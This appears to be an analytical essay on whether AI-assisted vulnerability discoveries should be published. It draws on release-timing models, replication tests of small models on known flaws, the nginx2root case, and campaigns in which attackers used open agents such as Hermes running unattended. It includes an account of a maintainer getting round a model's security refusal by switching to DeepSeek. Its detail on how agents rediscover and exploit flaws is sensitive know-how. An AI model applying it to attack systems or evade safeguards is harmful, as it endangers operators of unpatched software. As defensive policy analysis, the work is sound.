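*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes part of this problem as a mathematical game between an AI lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first and chooses *W*, the number of weeks during which only the defender can use the lab's new model. If *W* = 0, both sides get the model immediately. The lab can also choose an embargo, which leaves both with the previous model.

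The other two then race over a few vulnerabilities, each taking one action per week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The adversary has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each action, except shipping a tested patch, succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model. Once the adversary has an exploit, it can attack every week, doing damage in proportion to the share of systems still unpatched. That share falls to zero about nine weeks after the patch ships, a figure based on industry data.

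The lab's payoff is

*U* = *u* − *cℓ*,

where *u* is the defender's welfare (minus the damage and the cost of the defender's own actions), *c* is the cost to the lab of each week's delay, and *ℓ* is the number of weeks for which it keeps the model from the adversary.

An action with a success probability of *κ* per week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives a rough estimate of how long each side takes. Landolt and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview has a 0.31 probability per week of finding a flaw and a 0.26 probability per week of writing an exploit. An adversary using it therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks. The defender needs 1/0.31 weeks to find the flaw, 1/0.31 to write the patch, 1/0.37 to test it and one week to ship it, or about 10.2 weeks in total. The table shows the same calculation with their estimates for the earlier Claude Opus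 4.6.

| Models in use | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Adversary, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Adversary, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, adversary has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

The full game gives the same pattern. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare hardly changed. The lab's best choice for Mythos Preview was to give defenders a 24-week head start, which brought the frequency back to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides, not on the level they share. When they varied the capability estimates within their margins of uncertainty,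 some head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the model.

Readers should not treat the 24 weeks as a forecast. The capability estimates came from five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1, that read benchmark results and guessed weekly success rates. Nobody knows what a week's delay costs a lab, so the researchers tried a range of values and picked one at which the best head start was neither zero nor the maximum. In the game, the defender can see exactly how far the adversary has got, which no real defender can, and the adversary cares only about damage. The game also leaves out any rival lab that might release an equally good model in the meantime.

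The game covers when a model is released, not whether methods are published, but the simple race gives a rough idea of what publishing a method would do. Suppose both sides have Opus 4.6, and a write-up raises each side's chance of finding a flaw from 0.22 to 0.31 per week. Each side saves 1.3 weeks, and the adversary's lead stays at 1.5 weeks. A publication that also sped up writing or testing patches would shorten that lead. In the full game, too, these two abilities affected the defender's welfare most. This favours releases that cover repair as well as discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly advise researchers to put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those.

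A blog post reaches everyone on the same day, so defenders get no head start (*W* = 0). To give them one, researchers would have to share the method with them privately first.

### Two predictions about AI agents

Carlini and colleagues expect language models, like fuzzers before them, to benefit defenders more than attackers "eventually", once developers routinely use models to fix bugs before releasing their code. They say that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI labs release models carelessly, and that the transition may be turbulent even if they don't.

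The release of the fuzzer cross_fuzz shows how such a transition can go. Zalewski released it on 1 January 2011, after it had helped find about a hundred bugs across all the major web browsers (Zalewski, 2011, *Announcing cross_fuzz, a potential 0-day in circulation, and more*). Many were exploitable, and some in Microsoft's Internet Explorer were still unpatched. He had given the tool to the browser makers the previous July. According to Zalewski, Microsoft acknowledged his report but did not contact him again until he wrote in December, when it quickly reproduced several of the crashes and asked him to postpone the release indefinitely. He refused, partly because he believed someone else already knew of one of the flaws.

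His evidence was a set of searches. eWeek's *Microsoft, Google Researcher Tangle on Security Disclosure* recounts that a developer had accidentally exposed the tool's web address, and search engines had indexed its files. On 30 December, someone at a Chinese internet address searched for two function names that were specific to the unpatched flaw and appeared nowhere else on the web. This suggests independent discovery, though it does not show what the person intended. Four days after the tool's release, Ullrich (2011) noted a newly reported Internet Explorer vulnerability in *After cross_fuzz leak* and wrote that new ones were no surprise following the release. He did not report any attacks.

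Both sides of the publication debate can use this case. A stranger had apparently learned of the flaw despite the secrecy, and months of waiting before publication had produced little from Microsoft. But the largest recorded gain for defenders came before publication. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed around ten crashes, built the technique into its own testing system in September 2010, and then found about fifty more bugs. It could do this because Zalewski had shared the method privately and it already had the people and machines to run it. The fuzzer analogy therefore supports an early, private release to defenders at least as well as it supports open publication.

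Happe and colleagues doubt that AI agents will behave like older tools. They name three things about an agent that nobody can predict: its behaviour, its impact and its users. The model may act differently on each run, and the user may switch to another model. The agent pursues a general goal rather than exploiting one known flaw, so its impact is open-ended. Almost anyone could use it, since users need little training and pay by usage.

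Older tools had some of these properties, but never all of them. A fuzzer may find anything, but according to Happe and colleagues it needs the kind of infrastructure that defenders have, and it produces only a list of crashes. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, let many more people carry out attacks, but they could use only the exploits its curators had included and had to choose the targets themselves. Agents have none of these limits, and attacking costs less than defending, so Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain in the short term.

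Happe and colleagues' contrast with fuzzers is only partly convincing. Anybody could download cross_fuzz, so the need for infrastructure did not keep attackers from using it. Skill was the greater obstacle, because the crashes Zalewski found were hard to reproduce and even harder to turn into exploits. Discovery agents also resemble fuzzers more than they resemble the attack agents that Happe and colleagues mainly discuss, since they can work in a sealed container and produce bug reports. But the model that wrote the report may now be able to write the exploit too. Their argument is strongest at that step, where it applies more to the model than to any published workflow.

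The two predictions also partly agree. Happe and colleagues accept that agents may eventually give more organisations access to security testing, and Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers may benefit first. They differ on whether careful release can prevent that early advantage. Fuzzers serve defenders today because software makers such as Mozilla built them into their own testing, and because projects such as OSS-Fuzz use them to help secure important open-source software. A comparable development now would be maintainers running AI searches on every code change and fixing the bugs found before release. Until that is common, the fuzzer analogy describes a possible outcome but doesn't show when it might happen.

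### When the readers are AI models

All of these theories assume that a person reads the publication. An AI model can now read it for them, either by looking it up during a task or by being trained on it beforehand. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's simulated attacks, argues that this removes a delay defenders used to rely on. An inexperienced attacker once had to study a new technique, set up a test system and work through the failures, but a model can now do much of that work.

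Experiments on both routes have used capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve hidden text and often publish write-ups of their solutions. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, gave models such write-ups as hints, after removing the answers. They collected 8,361 write-ups but could match them to only 150 of their 658 challenges. Where available, hints raised the success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. But each hint described the challenge the model was attempting, so the result is better evidence about write-ups of known flaws than about general methods.

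In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same group also tested whether write-ups could be used to train models. They started with 6,188 write-ups from 543 competitions. They had no working copies of the practice systems, so they had one model play the contestant while another, which had the write-up, imitated the computer's responses and gave an occasional hint. They then trained open models on 9,464 of these simulated sessions. The largest, Qwen3-32B, solved 22.0% of 323 test challenges before the training and 33.4% afterwards. The group had excluded write-ups from the competitions used in the tests, so the model must have learned something that carried over to new problems.

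It is unclear how much of the gain came from the write-ups, because a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, generated the sessions and the smaller models may have learned from its reasoning. The trained model was also still weak on harder challenges, solving 13.5% of the university-level ones. Still, *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) treats the result as evidence that public archives can partly replace expensive proprietary models and hand-labelled data. Anyone can then run the trained open model without a provider monitoring its use.

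In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, AI models extend the Goldilocks zone to people with less skill, because a model can absorb the published method for them. The common compromise of publishing a description but no code also gives less protection, since a capable model can write much of the code from the description. At the other end of the zone, the write-up matters less if a model can reinvent the method without it. Defenders have the same help, as McKee's example of automatic detection rules shows.

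Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, and he accepts that this will make it harder for newcomers to learn and for vendors to build detections from public research. An author who regrets a post can take it down, and models may then stop finding it, but nobody can remove what a model learned from it once people have downloaded the open weights. A single post makes almost no difference to a training set of thousands, so each author can truthfully say that theirs did no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule about the whole field was meant to address this excuse.

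## How much must an AI agent be told to repeat a discovery?

The uplift from a publication is the difference between what readers can do with it and what they could already do. AI agents keep increasing what readers can do without it, and a model that can use a write-up may also be able to repeat the discovery on its own. One way to estimate uplift is to give an agent less and less information about a discovery until it can no longer repeat it. The evidence comes from separate tests and incidents between 2024 and 2026, which involved different models and different software. The information given to the agents ranged from the exact piece of code that contained the flaw to nothing specific at all.

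### Given the code that contains the flaw

The small, cheap models in AISLE's April 2026 test had the most help, because Fort gave them the isolated code of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. It let an attacker who had not logged in take full control of any machine running a common file-sharing service. The mistake resembles the missing check in Ana's library.

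Each model received one function and some context, including the fact that the length of the data comes from the network. The models had no tools and gave one answer each. All eight found the flaw and rated it high or critical. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments).

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because finding it required recognizing that a comparison gives the wrong answer when two numbers are very far apart. Fort's grades for the eight answers ranged from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, reconstructed the whole published explanation and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B had done well on FreeBSD but described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios". No model was best at everything,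 and a good result on one flaw was a poor predictor of the result on the next.

The models did not have to find the right code, so Fort calls the results an upper bound. He also acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as advice to consider what happens when a number wraps around. He argues that a good scaffold narrows the search in the same way before it prompts the model for a verdict, but the test did not include a scaffold.

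Chase Brower, a user of the social network X, raised a second objection from outside the company. He gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran both versions through his set of models. The six models that completed three runs on each version flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong about the repaired code every time, and most of the false reports rested on the same mistaken claim about how the program stores a number.

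False alarms matter a great deal when searching a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a vulnerability. A model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones will produce 6,670 reports, only ten of them real, which hardly narrows the search. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound functions, there would be about 110 reports, which one person could check in a few weeks. The true rate for ordinary code is probably well below two-thirds, because the repaired function in the test looks very like the flawed one and the prompt encouraged suspicion. But this test can't establish the rate. Even GPT-OSS-120b, which was right about the repaired code in all three runs, could have a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, since a model with that rate would get all three right one time in 20.

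Fort replied that the false alarms support his argument because they show why a system needs a layer that checks the model's claims. This is a reasonable defence of AISLE's product. It also means that a cheap model alone helps an attacker much less than the headline of "eight out of eight" suggests, and that publishing the checking layer gives attackers real help.

Fort also asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's usual protections did not apply. All seven models whose answers he graded gave plausible plans. Kimi K2 pointed out that an attack could spread by itself from machine to machine, which Anthropic's post had not highlighted. Fort then told the models the main practical obstacle, that the attack needed more space than the flaw provided. Mythos Preview had solved this by delivering the attack in pieces. None of the smaller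 models proposed that solution, but several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication, by the company Vidoc Security. Vidoc ran two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. Opus found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Both models always found a flaw that made Botan, a cryptography library, accept forged certificates. In wolfSSL, a similar library, they identified the right part of the code but misunderstood the cryptographic rule it broke.

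Vidoc spent under $30 per file. At that rate, scanning a 1,000-file project could cost up to $30,000, while someone who already knows which file to examine pays for only one. Knowing where a flaw is can therefore save a lot of money before the patch comes out. Afterwards, the patch shows which function changed, and anyone can give that function to a model. For a simple flaw like FreeBSD's, an attacker then learns little from a published explanation of the mistake that a very cheap model could not provide.

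### Given a description

Someone who has the public description of a flaw, but not the code, still has to find the mistake and work out how to exploit it. The best-known measurement of how much a description helps is now old. In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities, but withheld their prompts from publication. Madhavapeddy (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that the agent exploited 87% of the vulnerabilities when given their descriptions from the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and 7% without the descriptions.

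The agent succeeded on 13 of the 15 flaws with the description and on one without it. With so few flaws, the true success rate without the description could have been anywhere from below 1% to about 32%, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. The agent relied mostly on a few sentences of description to discover the flaws.

The 7% is a poor guide to current agents, since Mythos Preview has found and exploited many flaws that nobody had described to it. As agents get better at working unaided, a description can also improve their success rate by a smaller factor. If an agent succeeds in a proportion *b* of cases without help, a description can multiply its success rate by at most 1/*b*. For GPT-4, the limit was fifteenfold and the measured gain was thirteenfold. An agent that succeeds half the time unaided can at most double its rate. Later evidence fits this pattern, though the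 tasks differ. In the capture-the-flag tests by Zhuo and colleagues, hints from write-ups raised the success rate by at most 64%.

A description saves time even when it doesn't change whether the agent succeeds. Madhavapeddy gives two examples from 2026. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a Python programming notebook, nine hours after the advisory appeared, although nobody had published a proof of concept. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came after 20 hours. The attackers may not have used AI, since a skilled person can also write an exploit in a working day.

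He also cites an industry estimate that the average time from patch to exploitation has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation now typically comes before the patch. This is weaker evidence about descriptions than it looks, because an attacker who exploits a flaw before the patch is out cannot have learned of it from the advisory that comes with the patch. The average also fell below zero in 2024, when, on Fang and colleagues' figures, an agent without a description could exploit almost nothing, so something other than AI discovery must explain much of the decline.

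### Given a rumour

Madhavapeddy maintains open-source software for the programming language OCaml, and the rest of his note describes a flaw he had to fix himself. In August 2026, someone using Anthropic's Claude Fable found a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. A carefully written request could make a server send files from outside the folder it was supposed to share. Madhavapeddy received the report privately through Jane Street, a trading firm.

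Before studying the proposed fix, he gave his own agent the affected code and asked it to investigate how the library handled file paths. Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions, and he did not have the special access Anthropic gives approved defenders. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems, and his agent wrote an exploit that worked against a test server on his own machine in under a minute. He concluded that he could have attacked other people's servers well before the patch was public.

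He then publicly asked other developers to review the fix, which would normally take a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began to receive requests that matched the flaw. He took this to mean that automated programs watch public code for security fixes and immediately try to exploit the flaws they reveal.

In the first part of this story, Madhavapeddy knew the library, the relevant code and the type of mistake. That is more than most people would call a rumour, and about as much as many short security notices contain. His experience shows that this is enough for an agent to rediscover a simple flaw of a very familiar kind, but not that it would be enough for a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, which several models failed to identify even when given the code.

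We can learn less about rumours from the probes, because the complete fix was already public by then. The probes may not have been a response to the fix, since path traversal is among the oldest attacks on the web and automated scanners try it on websites all the time. The timing suggests a connection, and comparing the probes with the site's logs from earlier weeks would help settle the question.

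Even so, Madhavapeddy's account is a problem for coordinated disclosure, which assumes that users are safe as long as the details stay secret. He argues that one person searching for a type of flaw can now reveal it, for example through a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten copy of the code. Simon Willison, a software developer quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), thinks that existing embargo practices cannot work when discovery is this fast. Maintainers often announce important updates in advance so that users can set aside time to install them. If the announcement names the component and the kind of flaw, an attacker with an agent may now be able to find the flaw before the update is released.

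Anthropic's restriction stopped a maintainer from examining his own library, but an attacker could have avoided the restriction by starting with DeepSeek.

### Given nothing specific

In November 2026, a case called nginx2root showed what agents can find with almost no information about where to look. nginx is a free program that receives visitors' requests on behalf of websites. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX* (Ohfeld and Schwartz, 2026) cites one count of more than 225 million websites that use it. It is one of the most carefully examined programs on the internet. The security company Xint found five vulnerabilities in it, each of which could let a stranger run code on a server.

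According to the company's account in *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* (Leano, 2026), two Xint researchers found the first flaw in mid-September using their own scaffold. Xint's engineers then turned what they had learned into a general feature of the company's commercial platform. To test it, a colleague, Tim Becker, ran the platform on a section of nginx about 50,000 lines long. Within 90 minutes it reported four more critical flaws. Becker pasted the reports into a language model and had a proof of concept for each in less than ten minutes. In effect, he had repeated Fang and colleagues' experiment, except that another AI system had written the descriptions.

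The platform worked "with zero human guidance" during the 90 minutes, as Leano emphasises, but people had made two important choices beforehand. Becker selected the section of code. More significantly, the new feature came out of a successful search of nginx, and the company then tested it on nginx. The feature might do less well on software that Xint's researchers had never studied, although Leano mentions that the original approach also found a critical flaw in a second, unnamed project.

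Ohfeld and Schwartz, of the cloud security company Wiz, list five teams that independently found two of the flaws: Wiz, Xint, Rapid7, Ikotas Labs and Metnir. The dates below come from Wiz and Xint. The company F5 maintains nginx, and the service HackerOne receives and checks reports for software makers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Xint's researchers find the first flaw |
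| 11 October | Date that Xint's timeline gives for discovering the set |
| 16 October | Xint reports the flaws through HackerOne |
| 21 October | Wiz reports one of them to F5, which replies that another team already has |
| 27 October | Xint's reports reach the nginx developers |
| 16 November | Wiz reports a second flaw, also on Xint's list |
| 18 November | F5 releases the patches, and Xint and Wiz publish |
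| 24 November | Xint publishes its account of the discovery |

Wiz used its own scaffold, Atlas, to find both flaws, then used Gemini 4 Carbon and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to confirm what an attacker could do with them. One flaw had been in the code since 2015 and the other for nearly six years. Ohfeld and Schwartz argue that such mistakes survived because following the interactions between distant parts of a program was too laborious, and that AI is removing this protection. They point out that a month earlier, separate teams had also converged on the same long-standing flaws in the PHP programming language.

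The companies' public statements conflict on whether only Xint found the main flaw. Brian Pak, Xint's chief executive, said in *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) that others had aimed AI tools at nginx and none had found it. F5's credits contradict this, and Leano acknowledged six days later that several other researchers had reported the flaw, though after Xint. Only Xint found three of the five flaws.

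Xint's *NGINX2Root*, a website about the flaws, was online on 18 November with instructions for fixing them and a link to a full technical write-up. Otto reported that each flaw came with a working exploit. According to KIberblick's *NGINX* (2026), a German account that does not name the exploit's author, an exploit for the main flaw was available on the code-sharing site GitHub from the same day. On the evening of 18 November, Holland (2026), in *nginx2root*, published the company Censys's test for the main flaw, with reproductions of three others. Leano's post on the discovery process followed on 24 November, six days after the patches.

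The severity of the flaws is also disputed. Censys' *Nov 18 Advisory* (2026) records that F5 rated all five critical on the newer of two standard scales but only high on the older one. Otto reports that the known attack on the main flaw needs about 128 gigabytes of traffic and cannot finish in time on a connection slower than roughly 300 megabits per second. It also depends on features that only some processors have. In *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please* (2026), Shah, a co-founder of the security firm Assetnote, places the nginx flaws among several recent AI discoveries that criminals could not practically use for mass attacks. He agrees that people should install the patches but fears that repeated alarms will leave defenders slower to react when an easily exploited flaw appears. If he is right, agents working without guidance are finding real flaws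 that are less useful to most attackers than their high severity ratings imply.

### A beginner with free models

Xint and Wiz employ specialists and have built their own scaffolds. Otto, the CyberScoop reporter who covered nginx2root, had neither when he used two free AI models and a laptop to find a flaw in a plugin for WordPress, the website software (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). Finding, testing and reporting the flaw took him six hours. A security company confirmed it a day later, and it now has a CVE number.

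Otto began by asking Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 what sort of software a beginner should examine. He wanted something that people used and that was complex enough to contain a mistake, but that experts had not already searched thoroughly. Gemini suggested WordPress plugins, particularly those that manage files, and he chose WPIDE, which has more than 40,000 active installations. Gemini then told him which files to open and what text to search for, and explained terms he did not understand. The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into making a change the administrator did not intend.

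This was a much easier target than nginx. The attack works only if an administrator falls for a trick, and Otto doubts that the flaw will cause widespread harm. We also cannot tell from one success how many other beginners spent six hours and found nothing. But his account is informative about methods, because he had no write-up to follow and Gemini gave him a usable one when he asked. It supplied the choice of target, the order of work and the vocabulary, which make up most of a prose description of a discovery workflow.

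The model presumably learned some of this from published write-ups. His experiment therefore cannot show that those publications were harmless, though it suggests that one more introductory guide would make little difference now.

### Rediscovery as an argument for publishing

Supporters of publication often argue that if several people are about to make the same discovery, keeping it secret only delays the benefit to defenders. The nginx case is good evidence for the first part of this argument, that several people can be close to the same discovery. The other teams found the two shared flaws before Xint had published anything, so they cannot have needed its write-up. They had also built their own systems, which suggests that different methods can lead to the same flaw.

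The practical conclusion for findings is to patch quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten capable groups are searching a program and each has a 5% chance per month of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, within a month and 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, within three months. This illustrates why a short embargo can work while a long one probably won't. Xint's reports took 11 days to reach the developers, a third of the 33 days between reporting and the patch.

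The argument from rediscovery is weaker when people use it to justify publishing methods. Shevlane and Dafoe's test is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and a discovery by another security company does not show that they would have. All five teams reported to F5 privately, and the flaws were not made public until the patches were ready. If every team can keep a secret, rediscovery among them is no reason for any of them to reveal it. Rediscovery by criminals or spies would matter, but they do not announce their results, so the number of groups known to have found a flaw is only a minimum.

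Only Xint found the other three flaws, which suggests that some of its discoveries may be harder to repeat. The other teams may have spent less time on nginx or looked at different parts of it, but Xint's new feature may also do something that their scaffolds could not. If so, a detailed description of the feature would help attackers find flaws they would otherwise miss, and the fact that other teams found two of the same flaws would not justify releasing it. To find out, somebody would have to give several teams the same code and budget and count how many flaws each one missed.

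### What a write-up still adds

A simple workflow like Anthropic's is the easiest part of a write-up to guess, because even a beginner can ask a free chatbot how to start. An explanation of a simple flaw also adds little once the patch is public, because a model can work it out from the changed code. For many simple flaws, a model can now work out a proof of concept from the patch too, so publishing one also adds little.

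Before a flaw is patched, the most valuable information may be a single sentence that names the program, the affected part and the type of mistake. That sentence can replace a search that would otherwise cost thousands of dollars. A company that announces "a memory flaw in the way nginx handles HTTP/2" two weeks before the patch could help attackers more than one that publishes ten pages about its scaffold without naming a target. Saying only that a model has found hundreds of flaws, without naming the programs, is much safer than either.

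Exploit details stay useful for longer when the exploit is difficult. In AISLE's test, the small models understood the FreeBSD flaw and could discuss how to attack it, but none found the solution Mythos Preview had used to deliver the attack. A walk-through that includes such a step gives it to readers whose models would not have found it. The same applies to techniques that make an unreliable exploit work every time or remove the need for an unusually fast connection.

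The parts of a scaffold that reject false alarms still help people find vulnerabilities, especially people who rely on small models. Fort's figures suggest that those models can recognise a flaw but often report one where none exists. Software that tests each claim automatically would turn thousands of doubtful reports into a list that one person could use.

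## Have attackers used published agents and write-ups?

Security companies have caught attackers using openly released AI agents. In three campaigns from 2026, investigators recovered the attackers' own files, which leave little doubt that they used such agents. But the agents in those campaigns break into networks or do general computer work. No threat report discussed below documents an attacker using a published method to find a new vulnerability and then exploiting that vulnerability against somebody. It is hard to tell whether this has not happened or has happened without leaving a trace.

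### Agents built for security testing

HexStrike-AI is a free framework that lets a language model operate ordinary security tools. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) described it as a "brain" that can direct more than 150 specialised agents. Within hours of its release, Check Point's researchers saw people on hidden forums discussing how to use it against new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use for remote access. Some compromised NetScaler machines went on sale shortly after the attacks, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws*.

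The evidence linking HexStrike-AI to those machines is weak. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes it as screenshots of posts by alleged attackers, and Daily Security Review acknowledges that nobody had confirmed a direct link. People who sell stolen access have reasons to exaggerate. The posts do show that would-be attackers noticed the release almost immediately.

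CyberStrikeAI, a similar platform with more than 100 built-in tools, appeared on GitHub on 8 November 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* followed its spread through records of internet traffic and scans. The company saw few servers running it at first, then 21 between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Sixteen of these were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. A server running the platform may belong to a criminal, a professional tester or somebody who is curious, so the figure of 21 is not a count of attackers.

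One of the 21 did belong to attackers. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that took over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which guard the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February. In several organisations the attackers copied every stored credential, and they tried to reach the backup servers, which often comes before a ransom demand. They got in through weak passwords on devices that had no second login check, and AWS saw no exploitation of any FortiGate vulnerability.

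AWS passed on the address of a server that the attackers used, and Team Cymru found a service on it that identified itself as CyberStrikeAI. Traffic records showed that the server communicated with FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) then reported that the attackers had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". This claim goes further than the evidence, which shows that the software was on a server used in the attacks but not what it did there. AWS, which read the attackers' plans and source code, does not mention CyberStrikeAI. It describes scripts that commercial models wrote for the attackers, along with open-source tools that testers have used for years.

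*AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide*, a secondhand report from Ampcus Cyber, says this group used HexStrike in an early phase of the campaign, in December 2025, and had moved to its own tools by February. Supporters of publication could argue that a group able to replace a tool within two months hardly needed it, while opponents could answer that the tool taught the group what to build. Commercial models wrote so much of the replacement that I guess the group could have reached the same point without HexStrike, somewhat later.

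Team Cymru also expects Chinese state hackers to adopt CyberStrikeAI, because its developer shared the project with a company that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence. The developer also once advertised an award from a government-run vulnerability database. These links are suggestive, but Team Cymru did not observe a state group using the software.

### Three operators with the same general-purpose agent

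Hermes is an open-source agent that Nous Research released in February 2026. It can do many kinds of computer work, keeps a memory of past sessions, and has a "YOLO" mode in which it runs commands without asking for approval. By July, more than 140,000 users had starred (roughly, bookmarked) it on GitHub.

That month, the security firm Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found three folders that attackers had left open on a server in Hong Kong. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) reports that the folders' 585 files showed the attackers had compromised several of the ministry's systems. Five of the files were logs of Hermes exploring the network, looking for ways to gain greater control and listing documents. The investigators could not tell how the attackers first got in, and they found no sign of data leaving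 the network. According to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, the ministry has not acknowledged the incident. Several clues suggest that the attackers spoke Chinese, but Hunt.io did not link them to a known group.

In the logs, Hermes explored a network that the attackers had already entered, and the operator told it to search at least one of the folders. Happe and colleagues describe this as an open-source harness autonomously hacking the ministry, which is more than the logs support. The attackers also had plenty of older published material, including a ready-made exploit for a flaw from 2017 and a well-known script that looks for weaknesses on Linux machines. Somebody had updated the script to check for three flaws from 2026.

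Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained fuller logs from an operator in Zhuhai, China, who calls himself knaithe. He connected Hermes to a DeepSeek model and gave it orders through a messaging app. In response to one order, Hermes accidentally made his entire working folder public, including his target lists and its own session logs.

In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow and found 84 installations of the program. Only one was running a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The agent then sorted recent proofs of concept on GitHub by number of stars and chose one for n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because it had 258 stars. This is a clear instance of Bostrom's attention hazard, since the agent used the stars to judge which of many public flaws other people considered worth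 exploiting. The agent found three vulnerable installations of n8n but could not break into any of them.

The same man, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 installations of marimo. Unit 42 thinks the agent failed narrowly, because only the targets' settings stopped it. The agent had also sampled only about 100 of the 25,209 n8n installations it could see in China, so a longer run might have succeeded. But exploits often depend on particular settings, and the recovered logs contain no record of a successful break-in by the agent.

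The most damaging of the three campaigns hit Taiwan's government between 1 and 4 July 2026. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), agents started from a single government website, mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. The operator had combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and added software to coordinate up to eight agents at once. During the attack, the agents looked up techniques in public vulnerability databases and on GitHub. They also found public documentation for the government's login system and reviewed its sample code for flaws, but the review did not lead to a break-in. The attackers got in through weak passwords and faults that ordinary testing would have revealed.

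Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and said it had investigated the sources and methods (Al-Monitor, 2026), but it did not mention China. The technical account comes from one company, Dream, which recovered an archive of about 1,400 of the attackers' files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* notes that neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed where the attackers came from. "Fully autonomous" is too strong, and Tenable prefers "near-autonomous" because people chose the target, set the goals and assembled the software.

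Only the Taiwan evidence credits a released agent with the break-in itself.

| Campaign | Released agent | Evidence that the attackers ran it | Did it get them in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrix NetScaler, 2025 | HexStrike-AI | Forum posts | Unknown |
| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | CyberStrikeAI | Label on one of the attackers' servers | Unknown |
| Zhuhai operator, 2026 | Hermes | Session logs | No |
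| Thai finance ministry, 2026 | Hermes | Five log files | Unknown |
| Taiwanese government, 2026 | Hermes and OpenClaw | Archive of the attackers' files | Yes, according to Dream |

We can learn little from these cases about whether security researchers should publish their methods. Hermes is a general assistant, so restricting vulnerability write-ups would not have kept anyone from getting it. The exploit code on GitHub is more relevant, but each piece targeted one known flaw.

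### Signs that attackers read the research

The most direct sign comes from the FortiGate campaign, in which the attackers' plans, written by a commercial model, referred to academic research on offensive AI agents. AWS infers that the group follows this literature. But the model may have added the references itself, from its training or a web search, and nobody in the group may have read the papers.

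In either case, the research reached people who were attacking real companies, though it does not seem to have helped them much. AWS found the commands in the plans technically accurate, but the attackers could not adapt when a target differed from the plan. Their own notes record repeated failures against patched or well-configured systems. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, they were below the Goldilocks zone, with too little skill to use what they had. A better model might have made up for some of that lack of skill.

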